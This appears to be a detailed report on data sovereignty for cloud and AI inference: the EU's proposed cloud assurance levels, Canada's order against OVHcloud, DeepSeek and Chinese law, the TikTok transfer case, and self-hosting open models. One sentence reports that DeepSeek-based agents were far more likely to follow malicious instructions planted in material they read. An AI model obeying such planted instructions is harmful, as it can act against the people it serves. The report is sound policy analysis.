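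Level 2 matters most to Amazon, and its text can be read in two ways. A provider under foreign control must show that it has taken legal, technical and organisational measures to ensure that access to customer data by a foreign state or company "is prevented". Under the stricter annex on evidence, auditors should ask for proof that the provider is unable, "legally, technically and operationally", to comply with any foreign request for customer data, including encrypted data.

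If auditors take those words literally, an American-owned service that runs models for its customers would struggle to pass, because its software needs prompts in plaintext and its owner could order a change to that software. Hardware that hides prompts from the operator might be the only convincing proof. If auditors accept separate companies, European staff and refusal procedures, Amazon's sovereign cloud is well placed to reach level 2. The recital about existing offers suggests the strict reading. But the Commission deliberately left level 2 open to foreign-owned providers, which would make little sense if none could reach it.

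Inconsistencies in the drafting add to the doubt. Under the annex on evidence, auditors should also ask a foreign-controlled provider for a Commission decision approving its home country, although the criteria require that decision only at level 3. Both annexes cite Article 19 as the basis for such decisions, but the proposal provides for them in Article 18.

To decide who controls a provider, auditors would look beyond majority ownership to everyone who holds at least 5% of the shares or votes, to veto rights, and to loans or very long supply contracts that give similar influence. This could be a problem for S3NS, Bleu and Delos, which each depend on one American supplier for most of their software. However, under a note in the annex on evidence, joint ventures between a European and a foreign company can qualify for level 3. The three companies would not qualify for level 4 as long as Google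 or Microsoft decides how the software develops.

The criteria do not cover hardware, so a level 4 cloud could run on American GPUs. It would probably have to for large models.

The proposal is less clear about models. It defines software as computer code, by reference to an earlier law, but a model consists mainly of numbers that code uses. If a model counts as software, level 4, the highest, would exclude GPT and Claude because their American developers control how they change. If it doesn't, a ministry could run either of them at that level if the developer let a European company host it. The levels apply to cloud services, and it is also uncertain whether every company selling access to a model would count as a cloud provider. The Commission seems to intend that they would. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*,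 it presented the four tiers as a way for providers of both cloud and AI services to prove their standing.

### Whether the United States could qualify for level 3

Article 18 lets the Commission approve a foreign country, so that providers under its control can apply for level 3. The country must meet all of six conditions:

1. It has an adequacy decision under the GDPR.
2. It has no measures that give it control over the provider in conflict with Article 32 of the Data Act.
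3. It has no measures to make the provider disrupt its service or apply foreign sanctions, unless European or national law also accepts them.
4. It does not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology.
5. Its market is open to European cloud companies.
6. It gives European-controlled cloud services equivalent access to its public contracts.

The United States would very probably not meet the conditions. Its sanctions laws bind American companies everywhere, which breaches the third condition, and its export controls on advanced chips are hard to reconcile with the fourth. Its adequacy decision covers only companies that participate in the Data Privacy Framework, and under a recital, the Commission should consider such limits.

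The countries that could qualify are likely to be close partners of the EU. The Commission discussed its plans in advance with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, all of which have adequacy decisions. Even a British provider would need the Commission to accept that Britain's powers to demand data held abroad meet the second condition.

### Which public purchases it would cover

The levels would bind public buyers. Within a year of the law entering into force, and every two years after, each member state would have to identify public activities that help preserve public order. These activities could be in defence, policing, justice and national security, or in sectors that EU cybersecurity law already lists, including health, energy and transport. The state would then assign each activity level 2, 3 or 4.

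Public bodies would have to buy services at the assigned level for those activities and use at least level 1 for everything else. A body that has to change provider would have at most 12 months to do so. The Commission could overrule a member state that set a level too low. According to the proposal, most public services are not expected to need the highest levels.

The level required for a public hospital in Munich would depend on the German assessment. Health is on the list of sectors, but summarising discharge letters may not count as preserving public order. At level 1, the hospital could keep using the European subsidiary of an American company as long as the data stayed in the EU. An emergency dispatch service would be more likely to need level 2 or 3. Defence is the only activity for which the proposal expressly calls for the highest level.

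A buyer could depart from the rules in three cases: if no recognised service met its needs and no reasonable alternative existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. A ministry that wanted a particular American model could try to use the first exception. The only safeguard against this in the text is a ban on artificially narrowing a tender.

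Private hospitals, banks and energy companies could carry out similar assessments voluntarily. The Commission could later require companies in highly critical sectors to carry them out and to take measures to reduce the risks.

The law is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council must both agree to it. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) treated it as a proposal in August, as did the US Secretary of State's instruction to American diplomats in late November. If it entered into force at the end of 2027, the first assessments would be due at the end of 2028, and some ministries would have until late 2029 to complete a move.

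### SecNumCloud and the Commission's own purchases

The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, describes the proposal as an attempt to scale up concepts that member states have already tested, above all France's SecNumCloud. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI awards this security label. Since 2022, the label's rules have included protection against non-EU laws. No single company based outside the EU may hold more than 24% of a certified provider, and together such companies may hold no more than 39%.

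SecNumCloud therefore excludes Amazon's sovereign cloud regardless of who staffs it, but a cloud that runs on American software can qualify, as S3NS did in December 2025. The Commission's proposal replaces the fixed percentages with a case-by-case test of decisive influence. That test is harder to evade through contracts, but providers can't predict as easily whether they will pass.

Levels 2 to 4 of the proposed law call for a European cybersecurity certificate for cloud services, which does not exist yet. EU governments have been arguing for years over a draft scheme, partly about whether it should contain sovereignty rules like the French ones. Until they adopt one, national schemes such as SecNumCloud would be used instead.

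The Commission has also tried out sovereignty scoring in its own cloud purchases. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025 sets eight objectives, from legal control to supply chains, and five assurance levels, from 0 to 4, as Bitkom, the German digital industry association, explains in *Assessing Cloud Sovereignty* (2026). In April 2026 the Commission used the framework to award four providers a €180 million cloud contract for EU institutions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system*.

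The European Commission's *Sovereign cloud framework explained* (2026), published after many questions about the method, describes two scores. The first is a threshold that a provider has to reach, where level 2 means data sovereignty, level 3 means technological autonomy and level 4 means full sovereignty. The second is an overall score based on 48 criteria.

A provider with excellent security and many European suppliers could get a high overall score even if a foreign court had power over its owner. The threshold prevents that only if the buyer sets it high enough. The proposed law avoids this problem for its assurance levels, because a provider must meet every criterion to reach a level. It would still require buyers of innovative cloud and AI services to award points for European technology, but a recital suggests a maximum of 15 out of 120 so that these points do not decide the contract.

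### The argument over the law

The Commission's main argument is that Europe depends on foreign cloud providers. Three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70% of the European cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, where it has stayed. The Commission adds that the Data Privacy Framework covers data transfers but not the risk that a foreign government could interrupt a service.

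Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* reports that a leading American AI model was abruptly suspended nine days after the proposal, and presents this as proof of Europe's dependence on American technology. The suspension shows that European users can lose a model overnight, but moving the servers or changing their owner would not have prevented it. The proposal's evidence rules are more useful here, because they say providers at levels 2 to 4 should identify alternative software and test a plan for switching to it. If these rules were applied to models, a hospital that lost one would have a working replacement.

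Eurosmart (2026), an association of digital security companies, wants the proposal to go further and require private operators in highly critical sectors to use services at level 3 or 4. This would exclude American-owned clouds from much of European banking and energy, and some of Eurosmart's members would gain business from stricter rules. The requirement would also come early, since few services can yet show that they meet level 3.

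Electron Libre's *72 mentions of "sovereignty," zero definitions* reports that American companies have criticised the framework. The French outlet is right that the proposal uses "sovereignty" constantly and never defines it, but this has little legal effect because the annex sets out what each level demands. A more serious problem is that the Commission could change the annex by delegated act, a procedure in which Parliament and the Council can object to the text but not amend it. The Commission would have to review the annex at least every 18 months. A provider might invest for years to reach level 3 and then find that the criteria had changed.

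The American government sees the rules as a trade barrier. The Commission relies on an exception in the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement for measures necessary to protect public order, so the proposal ties levels 2 to 4 to public order rather than industrial policy. The public-order argument is fairly strong for defence and policing. It is weaker for level 1, which would apply to every public body, although that level does not exclude American-owned providers.

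Enforcement may be the weakest part of the proposal. Providers would choose and pay their own auditors, subject to independence rules and a ban on fees that depend on the result. Only the authority in the country of a provider's main establishment could enforce the rules. Other countries' authorities could object to a recognition, and the Commission would decide disputes. For Amazon's sovereign cloud, the main establishment could be in Germany, where its companies and staff are, or possibly in Luxembourg, where the contracting company is. Providers would have some reason to put their main establishment in a country with a lenient regulator, as critics say American technology companies have done under the GDPR.

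Public buyers such as ministries can already copy level 3's ownership and support requirements into a tender, if they can justify doing so for that contract. They have a reason to consider this now, because a five-year cloud contract signed in 2027 would still be running when the first compulsory moves came due.

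## The Canadian order against OVHcloud

A court in Ontario ordered OVHcloud, Europe's largest cloud company, to give Canadian police data about customers whose servers were in France, Britain and Australia. Canadian authorities have since charged it with failing to comply. OVHcloud is a French group with headquarters in Roubaix, and the proposed EU law and France's SecNumCloud label both treat European ownership as protection against foreign courts.

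### Four IP addresses

On 19 April 2024 the Ontario Court of Justice issued a production order, which requires a company to hand over documents for a criminal investigation. For a national security case, the federal police (RCMP) wanted to know who was behind four IP addresses. The order covered subscriber information and metadata, meaning records of who held an account and how it was used, but not the content of any communication.

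The case therefore did not decide whether Canadian police could obtain a stored prompt from a server in Europe. But the police used section 487.014 of the Criminal Code, which applies to documents generally, and a prompt in an abuse-monitoring log would probably count as a document. Model hosts keep account records even under zero data retention, so a host that had discarded every prompt could still have told the police which customer used an address.

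The order named the French parent, OVH Groupe SA, and its Montreal subsidiary, Hébergement OVH Inc. The subsidiary runs servers in Canada but does not manage the group's worldwide accounts. According to court documents obtained for heise online's *Canadian Court*, the subsidiary had no technical access to the parent's data.

The parent preserved the records and offered to release them through the mutual legal assistance treaty between France and Canada. French authorities would then have checked Canada's request and issued a French order to the company. The French justice ministry promised to speed up the process. The RCMP insisted on getting the data directly, and OVHcloud asked the court to revoke the order.

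### The judge's reasons

On 25 September 2025, Justice Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order against both companies. David Fraser, a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands, explains her reasoning and his objections in *What digital sovereignty?* (privacylawyer.ca, 2025).

| Question | The judge's answer | Fraser's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Canadian subsidiary possess or control the data? | Yes. It had helped police with a foreign IP address before and could have data preserved | It had asked its parent for help, which is not control |
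| Did the court have power over the French parent? | Yes. The parent had a "virtual presence", since the group runs data centres in Canada and its website presents one global business | Parent and subsidiary are separate companies, and a website is marketing |
| Did French law protect the data from disclosure? | The French statute applied, but France rarely enforces it and there was no "real risk" of prosecution | A law binds a company even if prosecutors seldom use it |
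| Did the police have to use the treaty? | No. It is one option and can be slow | France had offered to act quickly |
| Should the court revoke the order anyway? | No. National security outweighed respect for French law | France would have supplied the data, so the order was unnecessary |

Fraser's argument about the subsidiary is persuasive. The judge cited a Quebec ruling that made TD Bank produce a foreign subsidiary's records, but a subsidiary cannot instruct its parent the way a parent can instruct its subsidiary. The judge's reasoning also gives foreign subsidiaries a reason to refuse informal help, because a court may later treat that help as evidence of control.

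Fraser is less persuasive about the parent company. The idea of a virtual presence comes from *Brecknell*, a 2018 decision of British Columbia's highest court about the classified-ads site Craigslist. Fraser points out that Craigslist had already promised to obey a Canadian order, whereas OVHcloud rejected the court's authority. That difference is real, but Alberta's appeal court followed *Brecknell* in a 2022 case about Facebook records, and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear an appeal. A trial judge in Ontario had little reason to depart from those rulings.

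OVHcloud's best argument is probably that Canada could have requested the data through its treaty with France. The usual reason for bypassing such treaties is that they take months or years, but the French authorities had promised to be quick, and OVHcloud (2026) says they would have needed only weeks.

### The French blocking statute

France's blocking statute is Law 68-678 of 26 July 1968. Article 1 bans giving foreign public authorities information that affects French security, sovereignty, public order or essential economic interests. Article 1 bis requires anyone who gathers evidence for foreign proceedings to use the applicable treaties. An individual who breaks the law risks six months in prison and an €18,000 fine, and a company risks a €90,000 fine. The government gave these figures in a reply to a member of parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Décision d'un tribunal canadien concernant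 OVHcloud*). It also confirmed that the law covers foreign demands for data on servers in France.

Since 2022, companies have been able to ask SISSE, an office of the economy ministry, for a formal opinion on whether the law applies, which they can show to the foreign authority. SISSE wrote two letters about the RCMP's demand, in May 2024 and January 2025, both stating that direct disclosure would be illegal.

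The judge accepted the letters as a correct account of French law but gave them little weight. Other courts have treated the statute similarly. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* that it did not stop American judges from ordering French companies to produce evidence. The best-known French conviction under the statute is of a lawyer fined €10,000 in 2007. So a blocking statute helps a company in a foreign court mainly if the judge believes the home state will prosecute. France could make the threat credible by prosecuting companies that obey foreign orders, but it would then be punishing the firms it wants to protect.

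Article 48 of the GDPR adds a second prohibition. It applies because the Canadian court addressed a company in France directly. The order is not enforceable there because the police did not use the treaty. Canada's adequacy decision doesn't help the police, since it covers commercial organisations, not the police. A Canadian court can still punish OVHcloud in Canada.

Canadian judges sometimes accommodate European law. *International Comity Prevails* (2024), by BMW's law firm, Fasken, reports that an Ontario appeal court let BMW black out irrelevant personal data in a civil suit because of the GDPR. This did little harm to the other side because the data didn't matter to the case, whereas in the OVHcloud case the police wanted the personal data itself.

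### From judicial review to criminal charges

Perkins-McVey gave OVHcloud until 27 October 2025 to hand over the data. Late that month the company asked a higher court, the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, to review her decision and suspend the order in the meantime. Its lawyers argued that Canadian courts should avoid ordering citizens of a friendly state to commit crimes at home, especially when a treaty offers another way to get the data.

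On 31 July 2026 OVHcloud confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and with obstruction of justice. Both say they will contest the charges. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a verdict or a ruling on the review. The Superior Court could still overturn the September 2025 decision, which came from a lower court.

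The criminal charges against OVHcloud imply that the RCMP still lacked at least some of the data more than two years after the order. OVHcloud has been able to hold out so far because its records and head office are in France, where a Canadian court cannot enforce anything by itself. By refusing, it risks its Canadian business, including two data centres, and its managers' freedom to travel to Canada. Amazon could not resist an American warrant for long, because its headquarters and senior executives are in the United States.

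### Similar powers in Quebec, Britain and the EU

The Ontario order follows an established Canadian practice. In 2022 the Quebec Superior Court considered a request by Montreal police for a Snapchat user's subscriber, transmission and location data. The suspect lived in Quebec, but the data were in California and nobody could open them from Canada. McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police* explains that the court required only that Snap have a real and substantial connection to Canada, which it had through its services there and its Toronto office. The court added that refusing such an order can be an offence in Canada even if complying would break a foreign law.

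A Canadian production order covers only documents that the company has when it receives the order. The Supreme Court of Canada held in a case about the phone company Telus that police who want each day's new text messages need the stricter authorisation for wiretaps. Police who wanted a hospital's future prompts would probably need the same authorisation.

Britain relies more on agreements with other countries. Under the Crime (Overseas Production Orders) Act 2019, a judge can order a company abroad to produce electronic data, including content, but only where Britain has an agreement with the other country that allows it, as it does with the United States. If Canada had taken this approach, the RCMP would have needed France to agree to such orders in advance.

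The EU's e-Evidence Regulation comes closer to the Canadian position than European complaints about foreign orders might suggest. It lets authorities in one member state order data directly from a provider in another, wherever the provider stores them, and its text sets 18 August 2026 as the date from which it applies. Its main rules are these:

- A prosecutor can order subscriber data for any offence. Only a judge can order content, and generally only for offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.
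- The provider has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency.
- For content, the issuing authority must usually notify the authorities in the provider's country, who can refuse on limited grounds.
- A provider that would break a non-EU country's law by complying can object, and a court in the issuing state then decides.

The regulation applies to any company that offers its services in the EU. A French judge could therefore order an American provider to produce data stored in Virginia, on a theory much like the one Perkins-McVey applied to OVHcloud. The member states consented to this system by adopting it together, but the United States and Canada did not, and their main protection is the procedure for objections.

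Whether the regulation covers AI inference is less certain. Apart from communication services, it covers services that store or process data for users only if storage is a defining part of the service, so a chatbot that saves conversations probably qualifies, but a model API with zero data retention may not. The Munich hospital has a further safeguard, because investigators may go directly to a processor only if they cannot identify the controller or if approaching the controller could harm the investigation. A French judge who wanted the courier's discharge letter would therefore normally have to go to the hospital, not to its model host.

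### European AI providers with business abroad

OVHcloud is becoming an AI provider. In March, OVHcloud (2026) announced that it was buying Dragon LLM, a developer of specialised language models. *OVH annonce Olala mini 7A1B* introduces the company's first family of its own models. If OVHcloud hosted the hospital's model, a Canadian judge who followed the Ontario decision could order it to hand over any prompts it had stored.

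The same reasoning would apply to Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known developer of language models. Mistral sells its services online worldwide and has offices in the United States and Britain. Under the Canadian cases, having paying customers in Canada might be enough for a Canadian court to order it to produce data, even if it has no office there. American prosecutors could serve an order on Mistral's American business, and a court would decide whether that business controls data held in France. Or they could serve the French company itself and argue that it does enough business in the United States for American courts to have jurisdiction over it.

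Mistral would have a better defence than Amazon if its American staff cannot open European customers' data and its managers in Paris refuse to send it. OVHcloud had the same separation, but the first court to hear its case rejected that defence.

In *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act*, the Canadian lawyers Fekete and Salloum (2025) conclude that a domestic provider may escape foreign orders if it has no operations or representatives abroad and the data can be accessed only from its home country. They warn that subsidiaries, employees or even customers in another country can expose it to such orders. They also doubt that a provider confined to one country could match companies that compete worldwide. Their advice is for Canada, but competing would be at least as hard for AI developers in Europe, because training and running good models is expensive and a developer that turned away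 foreign customers would have less money to do it. The hospital could find a small German host with no foreign business, but would probably have to run someone else's open model on it.

The case also affects Canada's plans. *What If the U.S. Demanded This?* (Geist, 2026) reports that, in a leaked draft statement for an October 2026 summit with the EU, Canada said it would seek "associated country status", which would open level 3 of the proposed cloud law to its providers. The order against OVHcloud seems to conflict with European limits on government access in a way that would disqualify a country. If the Superior Court upholds the order, the Commission will find it harder to approve Canada.

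### Why a Canadian order is not like Section 702

Defenders of European clouds can reply that exposure to a Canadian court is a much smaller problem than exposure to American intelligence law. An Ontario judge issued the order, which named four IP addresses, and gave reasons that a higher court can review. OVHcloud could oppose it with letters from its own government. Under Section 702, the US government doesn't need a judge's order for each target, its directives are secret, and it can reach far more Europeans because so many use American clouds.

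This answer is right about intelligence collection, and it gives a defence ministry a good reason to prefer a European provider. It supports the usual argument against the CLOUD Act much less, because a judge must also approve a warrant under that law, and the warrant must describe its target. OVHcloud's customers may even have had less protection from court orders than Microsoft's. The Canadian judge overrode the written objections of an allied government that was offering the same data by another route, and no American court is known to have done that to a cloud provider under the CLOUD Act.

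European states also have intelligence laws. In France the prime minister authorises surveillance after an independent commission gives its opinion, normally without a judge. A German ministry that moved its prompts from Microsoft to Mistral would be less exposed to the US government but more exposed to the French government. Most German officials would accept this, since France is an ally bound by the same European human rights treaty, but they would be relying on trust in the French government as much as on law.

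## DeepSeek's own service and its models hosted elsewhere

The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, the billions of numbers that determine how a model answers. datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* notes that anyone may use and modify them. The same model can therefore summarise the Munich discharge letter on DeepSeek's servers in China, at an American or European host, or on the hospital's own machines. The versions can differ slightly, because hosts may compress the weights to save memory or add their own filters.

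Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate committee in May 2025 that the company's employees may not use DeepSeek's app, partly because it stores data in China. Microsoft had been selling access to DeepSeek's R1 model on its own servers since January. The two policies are consistent because DeepSeek receives nothing when Microsoft runs the weights. A weights file cannot send data to its developer, though the software around it might.

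| Where the model runs | Who can read the letter | Which state can compel them | What the GDPR requires of the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or API | DeepSeek and its contractors | China | Safeguards for a transfer to a country without an adequacy decision |
| An American host's EU region | The host | The United States, and the country where the machine stands | A processor contract, and a transfer basis if staff outside the EEA can open the letter |
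| A European host | The host | Its home state, and perhaps others where it does business | A processor contract |
| The hospital's own machines | The hospital | Germany | Its own security measures |
| Rented machines running the hospital's software | The hospital, and a landlord with deep enough access | Germany, and the landlord's home state | Its own security measures and, normally, a processor contract with the landlord |

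### What DeepSeek collects

By its own account, DeepSeek collects everything users type, their chat histories and uploaded files, and details of their location, devices and networks (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). It stores this data on servers in China and passes it to Chinese processors.

Prompts sent to DeepSeek's own service have been exposed to parties other than DeepSeek and the Chinese state. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories. In April South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had been sending the text of prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company in the same group as TikTok. DeepSeek said it had stopped.

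The hospital's use of DeepSeek's API would clearly be a transfer. The hospital could sign standard contractual clauses, but it would have to show that Chinese law does not undermine them. Section 393 of the German Social Code probably rules the service out anyway, because China is not among the regions where the section permits processing.

### Italy's block and Berlin's notice

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, days after the app became popular worldwide. The company replied that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian stores and was not subject to the GDPR. On 30 January the authority ordered it to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy.

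The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) gives the reasons. The website still worked, as did existing accounts, so DeepSeek was offering a service to people in Italy, which is enough to bring a foreign company under the GDPR. The order then lists the breaches:

- DeepSeek had not properly answered the authority's questions.
- Its privacy policy was only in English and left out required information, including the legal basis for each use of data.
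- It had appointed no representative in the EU.
- It stored the data in China, which the authority treated as a breach of the duty to keep data secure.

The last point is unusual, since most lawyers would expect storage in China to fall under the rules on transfers.

On 6 May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop transferring German users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for those transfers. The company did none of these. On 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The notice cited a breach of Article 46(1) of the GDPR, which requires safeguards for data transfers outside the EU. DeepSeek had not convinced the office that German users' data were protected in China, where the authorities have extensive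 access and users have no effective remedy.

Theodore Christakis, a law professor, objects to both the legal ground and the method, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Under the EDPB's guidelines, there is no transfer when a company outside the EU collects data directly from a user, because a private person is not an exporter. He also points out that the notice only informs Apple and Google of the allegation and does not oblige them to remove anything.

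The second objection is right. The first is right about the moment when a user types a prompt, but it may not defeat the notice. DeepSeek is subject to the GDPR for its European users, so it can be the exporter when it hands their data to a separate processor in China. The EDPB's guidelines treat a foreign controller's disclosures this way. Berlin's notice mentions such processors but does not spell out the argument. Italy's security ground avoids the problem.

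Both authorities also faced the obstacle that DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU. Berlin therefore turned to Apple and Google, which did. Google said at the time that it was reviewing the notice. Even if both companies had complied at once, an app store ban would not have affected DeepSeek's website or API.

South Korea got further with DeepSeek, which suspended new downloads there in February 2025 and resumed them in April after revising its privacy terms. In Italy, a separate case ended in January 2026 when the competition authority accepted the company's promise to warn users more clearly that its answers can be false. That promise is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's earlier statement that it did not operate in Italy. Neither outcome changed which country's law governs the servers.

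### What Chinese law requires

Two Chinese laws come up most often in this debate. The first, the National Intelligence Law of 2017, is short and general. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and lawful interests, but the law sets up no court to enforce this. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

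The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is more concrete. Under Article 35, police and state security bodies that need data to protect national security or investigate crime must go through "strict approval procedures", and organisations must then cooperate or face a fine. The state grants this approval itself, without an independent judge. Article 36 is a blocking statute that forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official permission. If the hospital's letter were on DeepSeek's servers in China, the company would need that permission to give it to a German court.

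Scholars disagree about how much these texts matter. In a 2018 opinion for the telecoms company Huawei, lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued that Chinese law did not allow the authorities to make manufacturers plant backdoors and did not extend to their foreign subsidiaries. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied the next year that no Chinese court would enforce the limits the opinion described against the security services. Jeremy Daum of Yale's China law centre thinks that foreign critics read too much into Article 7, which is vague and reads partly as a statement of principle. But he does not find this reassuring, because the authorities have other ways to obtain data from a company in China.

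The dispute makes little difference for prompts on a server in China, because Clarke and Daum both expect the state to get what it wants, and Article 35 gives it a formal basis for doing so. American agencies also choose Section 702 targets without a judge approving each one. But Microsoft fought a warrant through three levels of American courts and publishes counts of the orders it receives. No Chinese AI company is known to have fought its own government's intelligence services in court or published counts of their orders.

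How far these laws reach is harder to judge when the data are stored outside China and someone in China can only view them. That was the central question in the case against TikTok.

### TikTok and remote access from China

TikTok, which is owned by the Chinese group ByteDance, told regulators that it stored European users' data in Singapore, the United States and Malaysia, while ByteDance staff in China accessed it remotely for tasks such as research, customer support and content moderation. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2025), TikTok's lead privacy regulator in the EU, treated that access as a transfer to China and found it unlawful. It fined TikTok €530 million, of which €485 million was for the transfers and €45 million for a privacy policy that did not mention China.

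TikTok had done much of what the law requires, including signing standard contractual clauses and commissioning assessments of Chinese law from a leading Chinese firm. Those assessments acknowledged that several statutes, such as the National Intelligence Law, fell short of European standards. According to Simmons & Simmons' *International data transfers* (2026), TikTok argued that these statutes apply only within China, so Chinese authorities could not lawfully demand data that staff in China viewed but that stayed on servers abroad.

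The regulator rejected the defence in three steps:

1. Data that someone opens in China are being processed there for as long as the access lasts, and TikTok had not shown that the authorities could not obtain them during that time.
2. Because TikTok relied on the territorial argument, it never examined the problematic laws in enough detail, so it could not know which safeguards would work.
3. The safeguards it did use, such as encryption, keep out intruders. They do not stop a demand addressed to an employee who is entitled to read the data.

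TikTok lost because it could not rule out that Chinese agencies had read users' data or that the statutes covered remote access, although the regulator established neither. Its position weakened further in April 2025, when it told the regulator that some European data had been on servers in China, which it had denied for years. It said it had since deleted the data.

The Irish High Court upheld the findings of infringement on appeal in June 2026. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains that the judge held that an exporter must be able to demonstrate adequate protection, not merely satisfy itself that it exists. A regulator may find a breach by identifying a gap in the exporter's assessment, without studying the foreign law itself. This puts the burden on the exporter, which would be the hospital if it used DeepSeek's API.

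The court also found that the regulator had wrongly refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law, and had concluded without giving reasons that Project Clover, TikTok's €12 billion programme to wall off European data, did not justify a different remedy. These errors did not affect the finding of a breach, but they could have affected the remedy, so the judge set aside the orders to comply and suspend transfers and sent the question of remedy back to the regulator.

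The transfers have continued throughout. The High Court put the ban on hold in November 2025 because it considered the risk to users limited and temporary, while TikTok's losses would be almost impossible to measure. Reuters reported in April 2026 that the Supreme Court had agreed. At the end of June, the regulator said it would decide on new measures "in the coming period", according to The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026).

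The fine is not settled either. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the court had left it in place, but the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* describes the amount as left for a further judgment. The appeal on the fine was still open in mid-July, with guidance expected from the EU Court of Justice, according to *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court* (Newman, 2026). TikTok owes nothing until an Irish court confirms the sum. The regulator has collected barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion it has fined all companies, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

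Under the ruling, where support staff work matters as much for inference as where the GPUs are. If the Frankfurt branch of a Chinese cloud company ran DeepSeek's model for the hospital, and an engineer in China opened a log containing the letter to trace a fault, the letter would have been transferred to China under the Irish reasoning. The hospital should therefore ask where the people with access work, as well as choosing a region.

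### Whether running the weights yourself settles the matter

People who recommend open models often say that the hospital can avoid all of this by downloading the weights and running the model itself. That is largely true for access by foreign governments and by the model's developer. No model provider receives the letter, no transfer takes place, and no other company holds an abuse-monitoring log. This protects the letter more than any contract with a model host does. American prosecutors looking for the courier's letter would have to ask Germany, where criminal procedure generally bars police from seizing a hospital's records about an accused patient.

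The remaining objections concern what the hospital gives up and what it takes on.

Open models usually trail the best closed ones by months, not years. A discharge summary does not need the strongest model, so this gap will seldom be decisive for the hospital. A ministry that wants help with difficult legal analysis or programming may notice it more. Moving a model to Munich also does not remove its weaknesses. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 model were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read. This vulnerability matters if the hospital lets the model read incoming emails and act on them, and much less if the model only returns a draft to a doctor.

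**Cost.** DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and takes up nearly 700 gigabytes, so it typically needs a server with eight of the largest GPUs. At $3 per GPU per hour, renting one costs about $210,000 a year. If the hospital wrote 100,000 letters a year, each with 3,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, including the model's reasoning, the API would cost about $600 a year at DeepSeek's launch prices for R1. A Western host could charge ten times as much and still be far cheaper than the server, because the server's GPUs would be idle almost all the time.

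The hospital can narrow the gap by using a smaller model. One with about 30 billion parameters fits on a single large GPU and may summarise letters well enough, but the hospital would have to test this on its own German texts. Several hospitals could also share one server. Its operator would be a processor for the others, but it could be a public body in Bavaria with no foreign owner.

The hospital alone is now responsible for security under Article 32 of the GDPR, so it has to install updates, restrict access, watch for intruders and delete any prompts its own software records. This is easy to get wrong. In 2025 Cisco researchers found more than 1,000 internet-exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for running open models, and about a fifth of them would answer anyone who connected. In 2020 criminals disabled the systems of Düsseldorf's university hospital, which had to turn emergency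 patients away. Criminals are a more likely threat to a hospital than the NSA, and Microsoft's security staff are probably better at stopping them than a hospital's small IT department. A village practice would often protect its patients better by using a European host with zero retention.

A defence ministry is in the opposite position. It has its own security staff and secure buildings, its prompts are an intelligence target, and it can afford idle GPUs. Few options would suit it better than running open weights on its own machines.

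Many organisations that say they host a model themselves rent the GPUs it runs on. A hospital that does this controls the model and its logs, so the GPU provider has no archive of prompts to hand over, and the hospital can encrypt the disks with its own key. But disk encryption does not protect a prompt while the model is processing it. A GPU provider with deep enough access can copy the prompt from the machine's memory, and an American provider may have to help the US government do so under Section 702. To prevent this, the hospital would need confidential computing.

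## Inference the provider cannot read: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Confidential computing uses processors that keep a program's memory encrypted and inaccessible to whoever runs the machine. Apple applied the same idea in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which since 2024 has handled AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. If a provider cannot read a prompt, it has nothing useful to give a court or an intelligence agency, and its home country matters much less. However, researchers have repeatedly broken confidential computing hardware, and some of their methods require only brief physical access to the server.

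### What ordinary encryption leaves open

Encryption in transit ends at the provider's server, and a machine decrypts whatever it loads from an encrypted disk. Even if the hospital holds its own keys, the provider's software must be able to use them while the model processes the letters. So the discharge letter is still plaintext while the GPU works on it, even with all three protections in place.

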